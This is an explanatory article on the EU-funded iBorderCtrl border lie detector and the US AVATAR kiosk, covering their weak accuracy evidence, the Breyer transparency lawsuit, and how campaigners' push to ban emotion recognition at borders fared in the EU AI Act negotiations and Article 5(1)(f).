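# iBorderCtrl and the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and border lie detectors

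## What were iBorderCtrl and AVATAR, and how well did they detect lies?

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, was an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Its purpose was to speed up checks on people from outside the European Union who enter it by land. Much of it was ordinary border technology, but one component was an automated lie detector, the Automatic Deception Detection System or ADDS. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard on a screen while software scored their faces for signs of deceit. Researchers in the United States had already built an interview kiosk with the same ambition, AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time), and had tried it on volunteers at the Mexican border and on passengers at Bucharest airport. Neither machine became a fixture in Europe: according to *Automated decision-making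 and artificial intelligence at European borders and their risks* (2024), EU borders had no lie detectors or emotion detectors in operation. iBorderCtrl mattered politically all the same, because campaign groups and members of the European Parliament pointed to it when they sought a ban on such tools in the EU's new law on artificial intelligence.

That law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, and most remaining software has few or no new obligations. Like most EU laws, the Act began as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council,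 which represents the governments of the member states, each decided what changes they wanted. Negotiators for all three then agreed on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council voted on it. The Act classes lie detectors used by border authorities as high-risk, so it matters a good deal whether they work.

### An interview with the virtual guard

The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme put about €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) names Leibniz University Hannover, the Greek Center for Security Studies (KEMEA), and companies such as Hungary's BioSec and Spain's Everis among the 13 partners. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University in England built the lie detector. KEMEA's *i-BORDER Ctrl* gives the project's dates as 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019.

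In January 2019, *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019) described a plan for six months of field trials at four land crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. The trials seem to have run longer. *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019) reported that they lasted nine months, on the Hungarian–Serbian, Latvian–Russian and Greek–North Macedonian borders. Travellers could decline to take part.

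A traveller logged on to a website at home and uploaded an image of a passport. The avatar, a brown-haired man in a navy uniform, asked for details such as surname, citizenship and the purpose of the trip, and the webcam recorded the spoken answers. The system then issued a QR code. At the border, a guard scanned the code with a handheld tablet, took fingerprints and compared the webcam image with the passport. The tablet also displayed a truthfulness score out of 100. The number of answers the software had marked as false decided whether a suspect traveller counted as "medium risk" or "high risk", and the guard was then supposed to question that person further. Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* relays the developers' usual defence that the machine supplies a risk score and a human makes the decision.

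What happened between the webcam and the score is on record in some detail. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe a chain of neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The first networks locate the face and eyes in each video frame. Others register the state of what the first ones found, such as a left eye that is half closed. The software then condenses one second of video, or 30 frames, into 38 numbers about the eyes, the face and the angle of the head. It discards any second in which it has lost the face or either eye. A last network, which has learned from people whose honesty the researchers knew, converts the 38 numbers into a score *d* between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for a whole answer is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

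D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

An average score of +0.05 or more counted as deception, −0.05 or less as truth, and anything in between as "unknown", a narrow range on a scale two units wide. In the finished system, the avatar was also meant to change its manner between questions based on the score so far.

A reporter for The Intercept took the interview before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. The Hungarian policeman who read the result told her that she needed further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw the score only after filing a request under European data protection law.

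### The developers' own test

The published evidence for ADDS comes from one experiment with 32 people (the paper's abstract gives 30). Fifteen packed a suitcase with holiday things and truthfully answered 13 questions about themselves, the case and a real friend or relative. The other 17 lied. They received a false identity and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the experimenters hid something forbidden in a perfume box in their luggage. To vary the stakes, the researchers used different items: a test tube representing an infectious agent (with or without a video about turning it into a weapon), soap powder representing drugs, or seeds. The avatar at this stage was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden operator clicked from one question to the next.

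O'Shea and colleagues then tested the network in two ways. In the first test, they shuffled all the one-second samples together, trained on most of them and tested on the rest, and accuracy reached about 97%. But the network had been trained on other seconds of the same people's interviews, so it could do well by recognising individuals. The researchers acknowledge that the network in this test includes some information about the people it classifies. In the second test, they held back one liar and one truth-teller, trained the network on the remaining 30 people and tested it on those two. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs, and average accuracy fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers. These are the relevant figures for border checks, where the system would assess people it had not been trained on.

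Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The network was right 100% of the time for five of the nine liars, but only 10% of the time for one and 36% for another. For truth-tellers, accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%. Each participant was either a liar or a truth-teller, so a score such as 57% for one person must be the share of that person's interview that the network classed correctly. "75% accurate" therefore does not mean that it judged three in four people correctly. The figure does match the reporter's experience, since a tool that is right about honest answers three times in four would be expected to misjudge four out of 16.

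Two features of the design probably inflated the result. The team set the cut-off scores by hand, using data from the same experiment, and the lying and truthful groups had different proportions of women and men. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, note that the speaker's gender is one of the 38 inputs, and seven of the ten women in the sample were in the lying group, compared with ten of the 22 men. A network could gain a few points of accuracy from that difference without learning anything about lying. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance in gender and ethnicity, called the training data insufficient, and expected that more participants would improve accuracy on people outside the training data.

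### Can a face give away a lie?

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, of Cardiff University, think the network had mostly memorised its small sample. The dataset's 86,586 one-second samples all come from 32 people, and one second of a person's face closely resembles the next. The network therefore has to generalise from something closer to 30 cases than to 86,000, and it has 38 inputs for telling them apart. With so many inputs and so few people, some combination will separate liars from truth-tellers by chance. The critics could not inspect the data, so this is an inference, but the drop from 97% to 75% and the variation between individuals are what one would expect if they are right.

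They also object to the setting, because someone who hides soap powder on a researcher's instructions risks nothing, while an honest asylum seeker at a real border may be terrified. The system also works only if a facial movement reveals a mental state, that mental state reveals a lie, and the lie is a reason to stop someone at the border.

Older research offers little support for the first of those links. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 meta-analysis by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, who examined 158 supposed cues to deception and found most of them unreliable. One explanation is that honest people under questioning also try to look honest. The research chapter *Unobtrusive deception detection* likewise states that liars show no universal behaviour or bodily signals across situations. Emotion is also hard to read. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed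 the evidence on facial expressions in 2019, concluded that the way people express anger, fear or sadness varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that similar facial movements can go with different emotions. A person may scowl because of anger, concentration or bad light. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby, told The Intercept that iBorderCtrl was "not credible" for much the same reason.

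O'Shea and colleagues, the Manchester group, agree that no single cue betrays a liar. Their method uses combinations of many tiny movements over time, and it needs no theory of why those movements occur. They say that research on "micro-expressions", the fleeting involuntary expressions that the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, offers no persuasive evidence for use at borders. Critics have not always engaged with this position. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik object that capturing micro-expressions usually takes cameras of 200 frames per second, while ADDS used 30, but their objection is partly aimed at a theory that the designers of ADDS disclaim. In earlier experiments, Silent Talker, the patented system on which ADDS is based, classified between 74% and 87% of cases correctly.

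But a system with no theory behind it can be supported only by its data, and here the data came from 32 people acting out a script. Showing that combinations of movements reveal lies across ages, cultures and degrees of fear would take a large test on people it had not been trained on. The natural place to report one was the project's final summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, on the Commission's database of research results. The consortium wrote in it that the work had "validated the basic concept" and produced promising results for individual modules, but gave no accuracy figure for the lie detector. Its spokesperson declined to answer The Intercept's questions. The Manchester researchers continued the work, and in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) returned to automated detection with computer vision and machine learning.

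### What a flag would mean at a real border

Even if one takes the 75% at face value, there is a problem of arithmetic. Most travellers tell the truth, so a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are liars to catch. The US National Research Council made this point about the polygraph in 2003, concluding that it would be no use for screening whole populations even if it worked as its vendors claimed. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik applied the same reasoning to ADDS with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If 5% of travellers lie, the chance that a flagged traveller is one of them is

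(0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 13.7%

About six in seven flagged travellers would be honest. Roughly one traveller in four would have to be lying for even half of the flags to be correct.

To illustrate with rounder numbers, suppose 100,000 travellers take the interview, 1% of them lie, and the tool is right 75% of the time about both liars and truth-tellers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
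|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Truthful | 24,750 | 74,250 | 99,000 |
| Total | 25,500 | 74,500 | 100,000 |

About 3% of the flagged travellers are lying. A flag therefore triples the probability of a lie, from 1% to 3%, and a guard can weigh it alongside everything else. But a quarter of all travellers would face extra questions, in a project promoted as a way to shorten queues, and 250 liars would arrive with a score suggesting they were honest. For even half of the flags to be correct at this rate of lying, the tool would have to clear more than 99% of honest people.

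### AVATAR

AVATAR, the American system, is older than iBorderCtrl. It came from BORDERS, a research centre at the University of Arizona with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It is a kiosk with an animated interviewer on its screen and sensors that can track much more than the face. San Diego State University's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* (2016) mentions eyes, voice, gestures and posture, including curling toes.

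AVATAR's best-documented trials analysed only the voice. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports on two rounds at Nogales, Arizona, in the winter of 2011–12 and in August 2012. The 258 participants were volunteers applying for a fast lane at the Mexican border, and they had already passed background checks. The kiosk asked mostly yes-or-no questions ("Have you ever used illegal drugs?") and compared each answer with the speaker's own baseline, so that someone who was nervous throughout would not trigger an alarm for that alone. The officer then saw the answers colour-coded on a tablet. In the first round, green meant normal, orange meant one anomaly and red meant more than one.

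The trials could not show whether the coloured risk flags were accurate. The researchers had six weeks to prepare and set out to learn whether the kiosk could run an interview, leaving accuracy to later studies. The results they did record are not encouraging. The kiosk flagged about 34% of answers in the first round and 39% in the second, among people whom the authorities already considered low-risk. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers. It flagged American and Mexican citizens at similar rates. Observers' notes at the back of the report describe officers who did not know that the tablet application existed, and others who largely defeated the kiosk's purpose by sending applicants to it after interviewing them in person. One officer thought "voice quality" measured how well the microphone was working.

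Frontex, the EU's border agency, had worked with the Arizona team since 2010. It sponsored a field test at Bucharest's Henri Coandă airport from 9 to 13 December 2013, which the University of Arizona (2013) described as running alongside EU border guards. *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport* (2014) describes the avatar questioning passengers in their own languages just after they left the plane. Aaron Elkins, a developer, later told Airport Technology that the team had gone there to see how people interacted with the machine, which is different from measuring how many liars it caught. By 2016 Canada's border agency was also testing the kiosk.

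Best Practice AI, a site that collects business case studies, cites one researcher as giving AVATAR a success rate of "up to 80 percent" and adds that the system was too slow for heavy traffic. This is a best-case figure reported second-hand, so it deserves little weight. In August 2018, the University of Arizona licensed the technology to Discern Science International, a start-up whose president, Jay Nunamaker, was AVATAR's lead developer (Tumarkin, 2018, *UA Licenses Deception-Detecting AVATAR to Startup*). The university still presents AVATAR as a research highlight, though the centre behind it now calls itself an "Emeritus" centre of the Homeland Security programme.

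Neither the suitcase experiment nor the Nogales trials measured how often the system is right about real travellers who lie, which is what a border authority would want to know. The Manchester experimenters knew who was lying, but their liars were acting. The Arizona team tested real applicants with something at stake, but had no way of knowing which answers were false. AVATAR has the more defensible approach to signals because it compares people with themselves, whereas ADDS compares a stranger's face with those of some 30 others. iBorderCtrl drew more public scrutiny, including press investigations and a lawsuit over its documents. AVATAR's time at an EU airport passed with little controversy, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik remark that little is known about how such pilots turned out.

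### TRESSPASS: a successor without a verdict

Press accounts often present another EU project, TRESSPASS, as the next lie detector. It ran from June 2018 to November 2021 with about €7.9 million of EU money, and CORDIS's *robusT Risk basEd Screening and alert System for PASSengers and luggage* confirms that it built on iBorderCtrl's results. Besides interviews, it covered luggage tracking, searches of travellers' social media, and cameras meant to spot odd ways of walking.

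The relevant part of TRESSPASS was MMCAT, an interview aid later renamed the Interview Support System. While a human guard questioned a traveller, it monitored the traveller's face and posture and suggested emotions that might explain them. AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*, drawing on internal project documents, describes the underlying hypothesis as concerning signs of "insincerity or nervousness", and reports that the developers had used videos of American criminal trials in which witnesses and defendants were identifiable. In TRESSPASS's *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021), the consortium said it did not combine the tool with automated decisions, "so no automatic lie detection", and conceded that inferring a mental state from behaviour is much harder than inferring behaviour from a mental state.

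The trials took place at Terespol, on Poland's border with Belarus, and at the port of Piraeus in Greece. Volunteers played the travellers. In Poland they carried cards that told them how to behave, including whether to be nervous, so the tool was analysing acted behaviour. In questionnaires afterwards, two Polish guards rated the tool's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, and three Greek guards rated it at 4.7. The consortium published no figure for how often the tool's suggestions were correct. It rated the clarity of the tool's purpose as "low" and recommended another round of design and testing at an earlier stage of development. One guard had expected the tool to give a clearer decision. The consortium explained again that it was only there to assist, and recorded the episode as a warning of how such tools might be misused.

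## How did campaigners and MEPs use iBorderCtrl in the AI Act negotiations?

On 6 October 2021, two years after iBorderCtrl ended, the European Parliament criticised it by name in a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. The Commission had proposed the AI Act almost six months earlier and had listed border lie detectors as high-risk systems, which they remain in the final law. Opponents spent the next two years trying to move them to the list of banned practices. They came closest in June 2023, when Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition at borders, but the deal it struck with EU governments that December left borders out of the ban.

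### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's proposal

The October resolution had no legal force. It passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). In the resolution, the European Parliament (2021) expressed "strong concern" over EU-funded research projects that use AI at external borders. It gave iBorderCtrl as the example, describing the webcam interview and an analysis of "38 microgestures".

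In the resolution, Parliament condemned iBorderCtrl but did not ask for lie detectors to be made illegal. It asked the Commission to ban police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, and to stop funding research likely to have that result. An interview that one traveller takes at home in front of a webcam does not fit this description well, though AVATAR's airport kiosk arguably fits it better. In the paragraph before this request, Parliament called the scientific validity of "affect recognition technology" contested, but did not ask for a ban on it.

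Several summaries made Parliament's 2021 position sound stronger than it was, as if it had demanded a ban. Parliament's press release, *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, said that MEPs wanted iBorderCtrl "discontinued", although the project had finished in 2019. Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* had reported on the committee vote in June (36 to 24, with six abstentions), stating that lie detectors at external borders "should not exist".

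In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning manipulation by subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It did not propose banning polygraphs, but listed their use by police and migration authorities as high-risk in Annex III, along with tools "to detect the emotional state of a natural person". In most other settings, the operator of an emotion recognition system would only have to tell people about it. To get lie detectors banned, campaigners had to persuade legislators that the testing, documentation and human oversight required of high-risk systems would not be enough.

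The campaigners had support from the EU's own data protection authorities. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act. The two authorities called using AI to infer emotions highly undesirable and recommended a general ban, with exceptions for a few well-defined uses such as patient care.

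### The lawsuit over the project's documents

Patrick Breyer was the most persistent critic of iBorderCtrl in Parliament. He was a German civil liberties activist who won a seat for the Pirate Party in 2019. In November 2018, he had asked the Commission for the project's documents. The Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, handled the request and refused most of it to protect the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued in March 2019.

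EU law gives the public a right to documents held by EU bodies, but an agency may withhold a document to protect a company's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, therefore had to decide which passages were commercially sensitive, and then whether the public interest outweighed that sensitivity. Its ruling of 15 December 2021, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), lists 15 project documents, of which one was already public and the rest had mixed outcomes.

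| Documents | Agency's decision, 2019 | General Court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Document on the ethics adviser | Refused | Full access |
| Ethics adviser's first report, paper on profiling and stigma, legal and ethical review | Refused | Partial access |
| Requirements analysis, system architecture | Refused | Partial access |
| Data-collection devices, two communication plans | Partial access | Wider access |
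| Quality plan, four progress reports | Refused | Refusal upheld |
| Papers on the project's authorisation | Not examined | Agency must examine the request |

The judges left the agency to decide which passages to release by applying their reasoning. According to the English summary of the case by the Court of Justice of the EU, the agency could not withhold discussion of general questions that would arise whatever the design of the system. It could withhold assessments of the specific legal and ethical implications of iBorderCtrl, and the technical solutions under consideration. Patrick Breyer listed the topics that stayed secret as the legality of the specific technology, its reliability, the risk of discrimination and the measures to reduce that risk.

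The General Court rejected Breyer's argument that the public interest required disclosure. It agreed that the public has an interest in an informed, democratic debate on whether such control technologies are desirable and deserve public money. But it held that the results Horizon 2020 participants must publish were enough for that debate, because iBorderCtrl was only a research project. It found that Breyer had not shown that transparency mattered enough in this case to override the consortium's commercial interests.

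That reasoning depends on the published results being informative, and they were not informative about accuracy. Answering a question from the MEP Patrick Breyer, home affairs commissioner Johansson (2020, *Parliamentary question*) promised public research reports later that year, but the project's final summary gave no accuracy figure for the lie detector. In *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, Breyer adds that Johansson had to admit that the project never checked what share of travellers the system classed as liars, or how often it was wrong. He also reports that the agency told the court that a project's methods need not be scientifically recognised to qualify for EU funding. These are a litigant's accounts of his opponents, though the first is consistent with the missing accuracy figure.

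Breyer appealed only on the public interest, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, notes that the judges still found fault with two parts of the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had counted the right of EU institutions and member states to request project information as a safeguard for the public interest, but that information stays confidential, so it does not help ordinary citizens. The General Court had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice said that such a duty does not create a presumption that nobody has violated those rights. Neither error changed the result, because the General Court had added both points only for completeness.

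Press accounts of the case conflict because each side reported the part it liked. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* presents the 2023 appeal ruling as a plain defeat, while Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* presents it as a success. The 2021 judgment did force publication, but the 2023 ruling led to no further releases.

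In April 2021, before either judgment and within days of the Commission's proposal, Patrick Breyer publicised a communication plan whose redactions he had managed to remove. In the plan, the consortium acknowledged that using deception detection at borders would need "a statutory legal basis". "To foster such legal reforms", it planned to approach members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. Breyer called this a "scandalous abuse of research funds for lobbying". The plan does not prove that anyone carried it out, but it shows that the consortium was thinking about real use while the agency was defending secrecy on the ground that iBorderCtrl was only research. The General Court disapproved of Breyer removing the redactions himself and made him pay the costs of submitting the document.

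On the day of the 2021 judgment, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. EDRi policy adviser Ella Jakubowska said the AI Act would fail unless it "draws lines in the sand against undignified and scientifically-questionable practices like iBorderCtrl". EDRi highlighted the judgment's passage on democratic debate and acknowledged that the court had protected some commercial interests, but did not mention that it had also rejected Breyer's plea on the public interest.

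### From example to amendment

In April 2022 the two committees in charge of the Act in Parliament published a draft report with their first changes. In *A clear and present danger*, a briefing for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) welcomed some of the changes but complained that the committees continued to overlook migration. The briefing accompanied more detailed proposals from May 2022, *Uses of AI in migration and border control*. The digital rights group Access Now drafted these with EDRi, Statewatch, the Migration and Technology Monitor and PICUM, a network of organisations that work with undocumented migrants.

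The groups wanted several border technologies banned, including automated risk profiling of travellers and forecasts that help authorities stop people from reaching Europe. Their section on "AI polygraphs" covers two use cases, iBorderCtrl and AVATAR. On AVATAR, they quote Frontex, the border agency that had helped to test the kiosk, as saying that the performance of such systems "becomes dubious due to the risk of algorithmic biases". They describe iBorderCtrl in the present tense, as if the project were still running.

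They made three arguments for a ban. One was that the technology would discriminate, because a system that has learned Western ideas of how an honest person behaves will misread people from elsewhere, and will do so in asylum procedures where officials already tend to disbelieve applicants. They also pointed to evidence that facial recognition works less well on women and people with darker skin. None of this evidence came from ADDS or AVATAR. The worry is reasonable, because the Manchester developers admitted that their sample was unbalanced, but nobody has published a test of ADDS that compares error rates between ethnic groups.

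Their scientific argument was stronger. They cited the review by Barrett and colleagues on how poorly facial movements indicate emotion, and argued that automating a dubious method would not make it less dubious. Finally, they said that reading a person's face for signs of deceit intrudes on privacy and freedom of thought, and threatens the right to asylum, the presumption of innocence and the right to an impartial decision-maker. They rejected the usual defence that a human makes the final decision, because the machine's result would still influence it.

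Some of these arguments are more effective than others against the Commission's proposal. The requirements on data and testing are meant to catch bias and poor accuracy, so a defender of the high-risk category could answer that a tool as weak as ADDS should fail them. The groups partly anticipated this reply by doubting that even future systems could do what their makers claim. The argument from rights does not depend on performance, because if it is wrong to have a machine judge a refugee's sincerity, making the machine more accurate does not solve the problem.

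They demanded that Article 5's list of banned practices include AI polygraphs and similar tools used in migration. They defined these tools broadly as systems that claim to infer someone's emotions, intentions or state of mind, and their examples included "deception" and "truthfulness". The breadth matters because a lie detector need not identify any emotion, and ADDS produces a deception score from facial movements without doing so.

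### Arguing without the name

Later appeals seldom mentioned the project. Privacy International's *Joint statement* of 2022, backed by more than 190 organisations, asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration and called AI "lie-detectors" pseudo-scientific, but did not name any system. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition began campaigning in February 2023. Amnesty International, one of its members, wrote to Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, on 26 April, two weeks before the committee vote. Its *Open letter to the rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023) asked for a ban on "deception detectors" and other emotion recognition tools at borders.

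iBorderCtrl is in the letter, but only in the footnotes. Amnesty wrote that the EU supports such technologies and that they are "deployed at borders". The references for these two claims lead to the project's page in the EU research database and to a Commission article promoting it as a success story. The EU had certainly paid for the lie detector, but "deployed" overstates a trial with volunteers. For the rest, Amnesty relied on authorities. It cited the EDPB and EDPS recommendation, a warning from the UN human rights chief about bias and misinterpretation, and a UN expert on disability who was concerned that software would misread some disabled people's faces. That expert had recommended a moratorium until adequate safeguards existed, which is a weaker demand than Amnesty's.

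There may have been good reasons to leave the name out. A ban has to cover future products as well as one finished experiment, and the scientific criticism applies to any system of this kind. An opponent could also reply, as the agency did in court, that iBorderCtrl was only research.

Few documented statements by MEPs connect iBorderCtrl with the AI Act, and most of them come from Breyer. After he lost his appeal in September 2023, while the trilogue talks were under way, he said that he and his allies were also fighting "in the negotiations on the planned AI law" to end EU-funded surveillance technology. A majority of MEPs criticised the project by name in the 2021 resolution, but that resolution concerned policing and research funding and contained no proposed amendment to the Act.

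### A ban at the border, for six months

The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, kept polygraphs and emotion detection by police and migration authorities on the high-risk list, much as the Commission had proposed. Member states evidently thought lie detectors risky enough to regulate but not to ban. The Council removed some other uses from the list, including software that checks whether travel documents are genuine, and exempted police and border systems from registration in the Act's public database.

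By contrast, Parliament's committees voted on 11 May 2023 to ban AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The full Parliament confirmed the ban on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. MEPs justified it with much the same doubts about the science that the campaigners had drawn from the research literature.

PICUM's *AI Act*, a reaction to the committee vote, welcomed a prohibition that "explicitly extends to the EU's borders". The network understood it to include tools that assess a person's credibility, and recalled that immigration authorities in some member states had already tested such systems. But even Parliament's text, the widest version of the ban, did not clearly cover the technology that iBorderCtrl had tested. It banned systems that infer "emotions", while its version of Annex III still listed polygraphs at borders as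 high-risk, where EU or national law permitted them. The developer of a system like ADDS could have argued that it detects deceit, not emotion, and was therefore high-risk rather than banned. However, Parliament's definition of an emotion recognition system also mentioned states of mind and intentions, which would have supported the argument that the ban applied.

| Text | Emotion recognition at borders | Polygraphs at borders |
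|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned | High-risk, where the law permits them |
| Trilogue deal, December 2023 | High-risk | High-risk |

The trilogue ended on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The negotiators kept the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education but dropped it for police and border authorities. Polygraphs stayed in the high-risk category, where the Commission had put them in 2021.

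The governments' published reasons are general. When it announced the deal, the Council cited the need to preserve law enforcement authorities' ability to use AI in their "vital work", and the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. Confidentiality is a reason to limit what police must disclose about a tool, but it has little bearing on whether the tool should be legal. The needs of police work are more relevant, but only if the tools are useful, which critics of lie detectors dispute. The Council did not address that objection in its announcement or give a separate reason for allowing emotion recognition at borders.

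## Which uses of emotion recognition does the AI Act ban?

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Only this part of Parliament's proposed ban survived the trilogue. In other settings, including borders, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), with examples from call centres, supermarkets, schools and football stadiums. The guidelines show how the Commission expects regulators to apply the article, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

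### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and help courts interpret its articles, but they create no rules of their own. The European Commission wants regulators to read the list broadly, so an employer cannot escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry "attitude".

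Recital 18 does not treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so software that warns a tired pilot or lorry driver is not emotion recognition. Merely detecting an obvious expression is not emotion recognition either, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Software is emotion recognition if it infers an emotion from the expression, for example that a newsreader is happy or that a shop assistant who never smiles is angry with the customers.

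Biometric data here means data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice, gait, heartbeat or rhythm of typing. The content of a text is not biometric, so the ban covers software that judges a worker's mood from the way she types, but not software that judges it from the wording of her emails.

EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if it makes it possible to identify a particular person. The Commission points out in its guidelines that the AI Act's definition lacks this condition. However, under recital 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the term should be interpreted "in the light of" the data protection definitions. The maker of a system like ADDS, which reduces each second of video to 38 numbers, could therefore argue that its data isn't biometric because nobody can be identified from those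 numbers. The Commission's reading seems better, because otherwise much emotion recognition would escape the rules that legislators wrote for it.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions" and, unlike the Act's definition of emotion recognition, doesn't mention intentions or biometric data. The European Commission reads the two provisions together. In its view, the ban also covers inferring intentions, but applies only to inferences from biometric data.

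This matters for lie detectors because their makers could argue that deceit is not an emotion, as they could have under Parliament's text. The Commission lists lie detectors among the applications of emotion recognition, but only for police work, and it gives no example of an employer using one on staff. On the Commission's reading, a company that screened employees with ADDS would probably be breaking the law.

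### Workplaces and schools

Article 5(1)(f) applies to suppliers as well as users. A supplier may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service for the banned purpose, even free of charge. An organisation may not use a system for that purpose, even if it built the software itself. An employer who buys a general-purpose tool and uses it on staff for that purpose breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids such use. The supplier may be unable to tell how customers use its tool, but the European Commission expects it to exclude banned uses in its terms and to act if it learns of them.

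"Workplace" covers any physical or virtual place where people do their jobs, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also applies to recruitment, because the imbalance of power exists before an applicant is hired, so a company may not use emotion recognition on candidates in a video interview. "Education" covers public and private institutions for all ages, including their admissions tests. The pairs of cases below follow the guidelines.

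| Setting | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger by webcam and voice | Tracking customers' anger by voice |
| Supermarket | Cameras that track whether staff are happy | Cameras that look for customers about to commit a robbery, if they do not track staff |
| Online exam | Detecting a pupil's anxiety | Following a pupil's gaze to catch cheating |
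| Language-learning app that reads emotions | A school requires pupils to use it | A learner uses it privately |

A school may use a camera to follow a pupil's eyes throughout an exam, and it breaks the ban only if the system also infers how the pupil feels. The Commission also allows some uses in training. A call-centre worker may practise with an emotion recognition tool if the results never reach the personnel department and have no effect on the job, and drama students may use one in role-play if it does not affect their marks.

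The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. Medical use means therapy with devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, or help for people with conditions such as autism. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does a system meant to detect burnout or depression among staff. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to prevent theft. An employer could monitor the anxiety of someone who operates dangerous machinery only if that anxiety creates a specific danger, and could not use the data to assess the person's work.

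### Do the reasons for the ban hold at a border?

In recital 44, the legislators justified the ban partly by the weakness of the science. They pointed to the variation in emotional expression that Barrett and colleagues had described, and concluded that the systems have limited reliability, are not specific enough and do not generalise well. They were also concerned about the imbalance of power, because workers and pupils depend on the institution that would be monitoring them. This dependence makes it hard to refuse and makes a mistaken reading more harmful.

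These two concerns explain much of the ban's scope. The software is as doubtful when used on a call centre's customers as on its employees, but a customer can end the call. A patient, like an employee, is in a weak position, but may benefit from the tool.

The same logic would suggest a ban at borders. Travellers come from a wider range of cultures than the staff of most companies, and some are frightened or exhausted. The officer can refuse them entry, and an asylum seeker may have nowhere else to go. The European Commission accepts much of this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which repeats the scientific doubts of recital 44 almost word for word and applies them to emotion recognition in general. The Commission also warns that lie detectors can seriously affect decisions on entry and protection, that they carry documented risks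 of inaccuracy and bias, and that officers may rely too much on the output. But it gives these points as reasons for the high-risk category, whereas very similar concerns led to a ban in workplaces and schools.

There is still some case for treating workplaces and borders differently. An employer might watch a worker all day for years, and the worker might learn to act cheerful for the camera, whereas a border interview lasts minutes. The purposes also differ. An employer who wants to know how the staff feel can usually ask them, but a smuggler will not answer a border guard honestly. The Council cited needs like this when it defended the exemption for police and border authorities.

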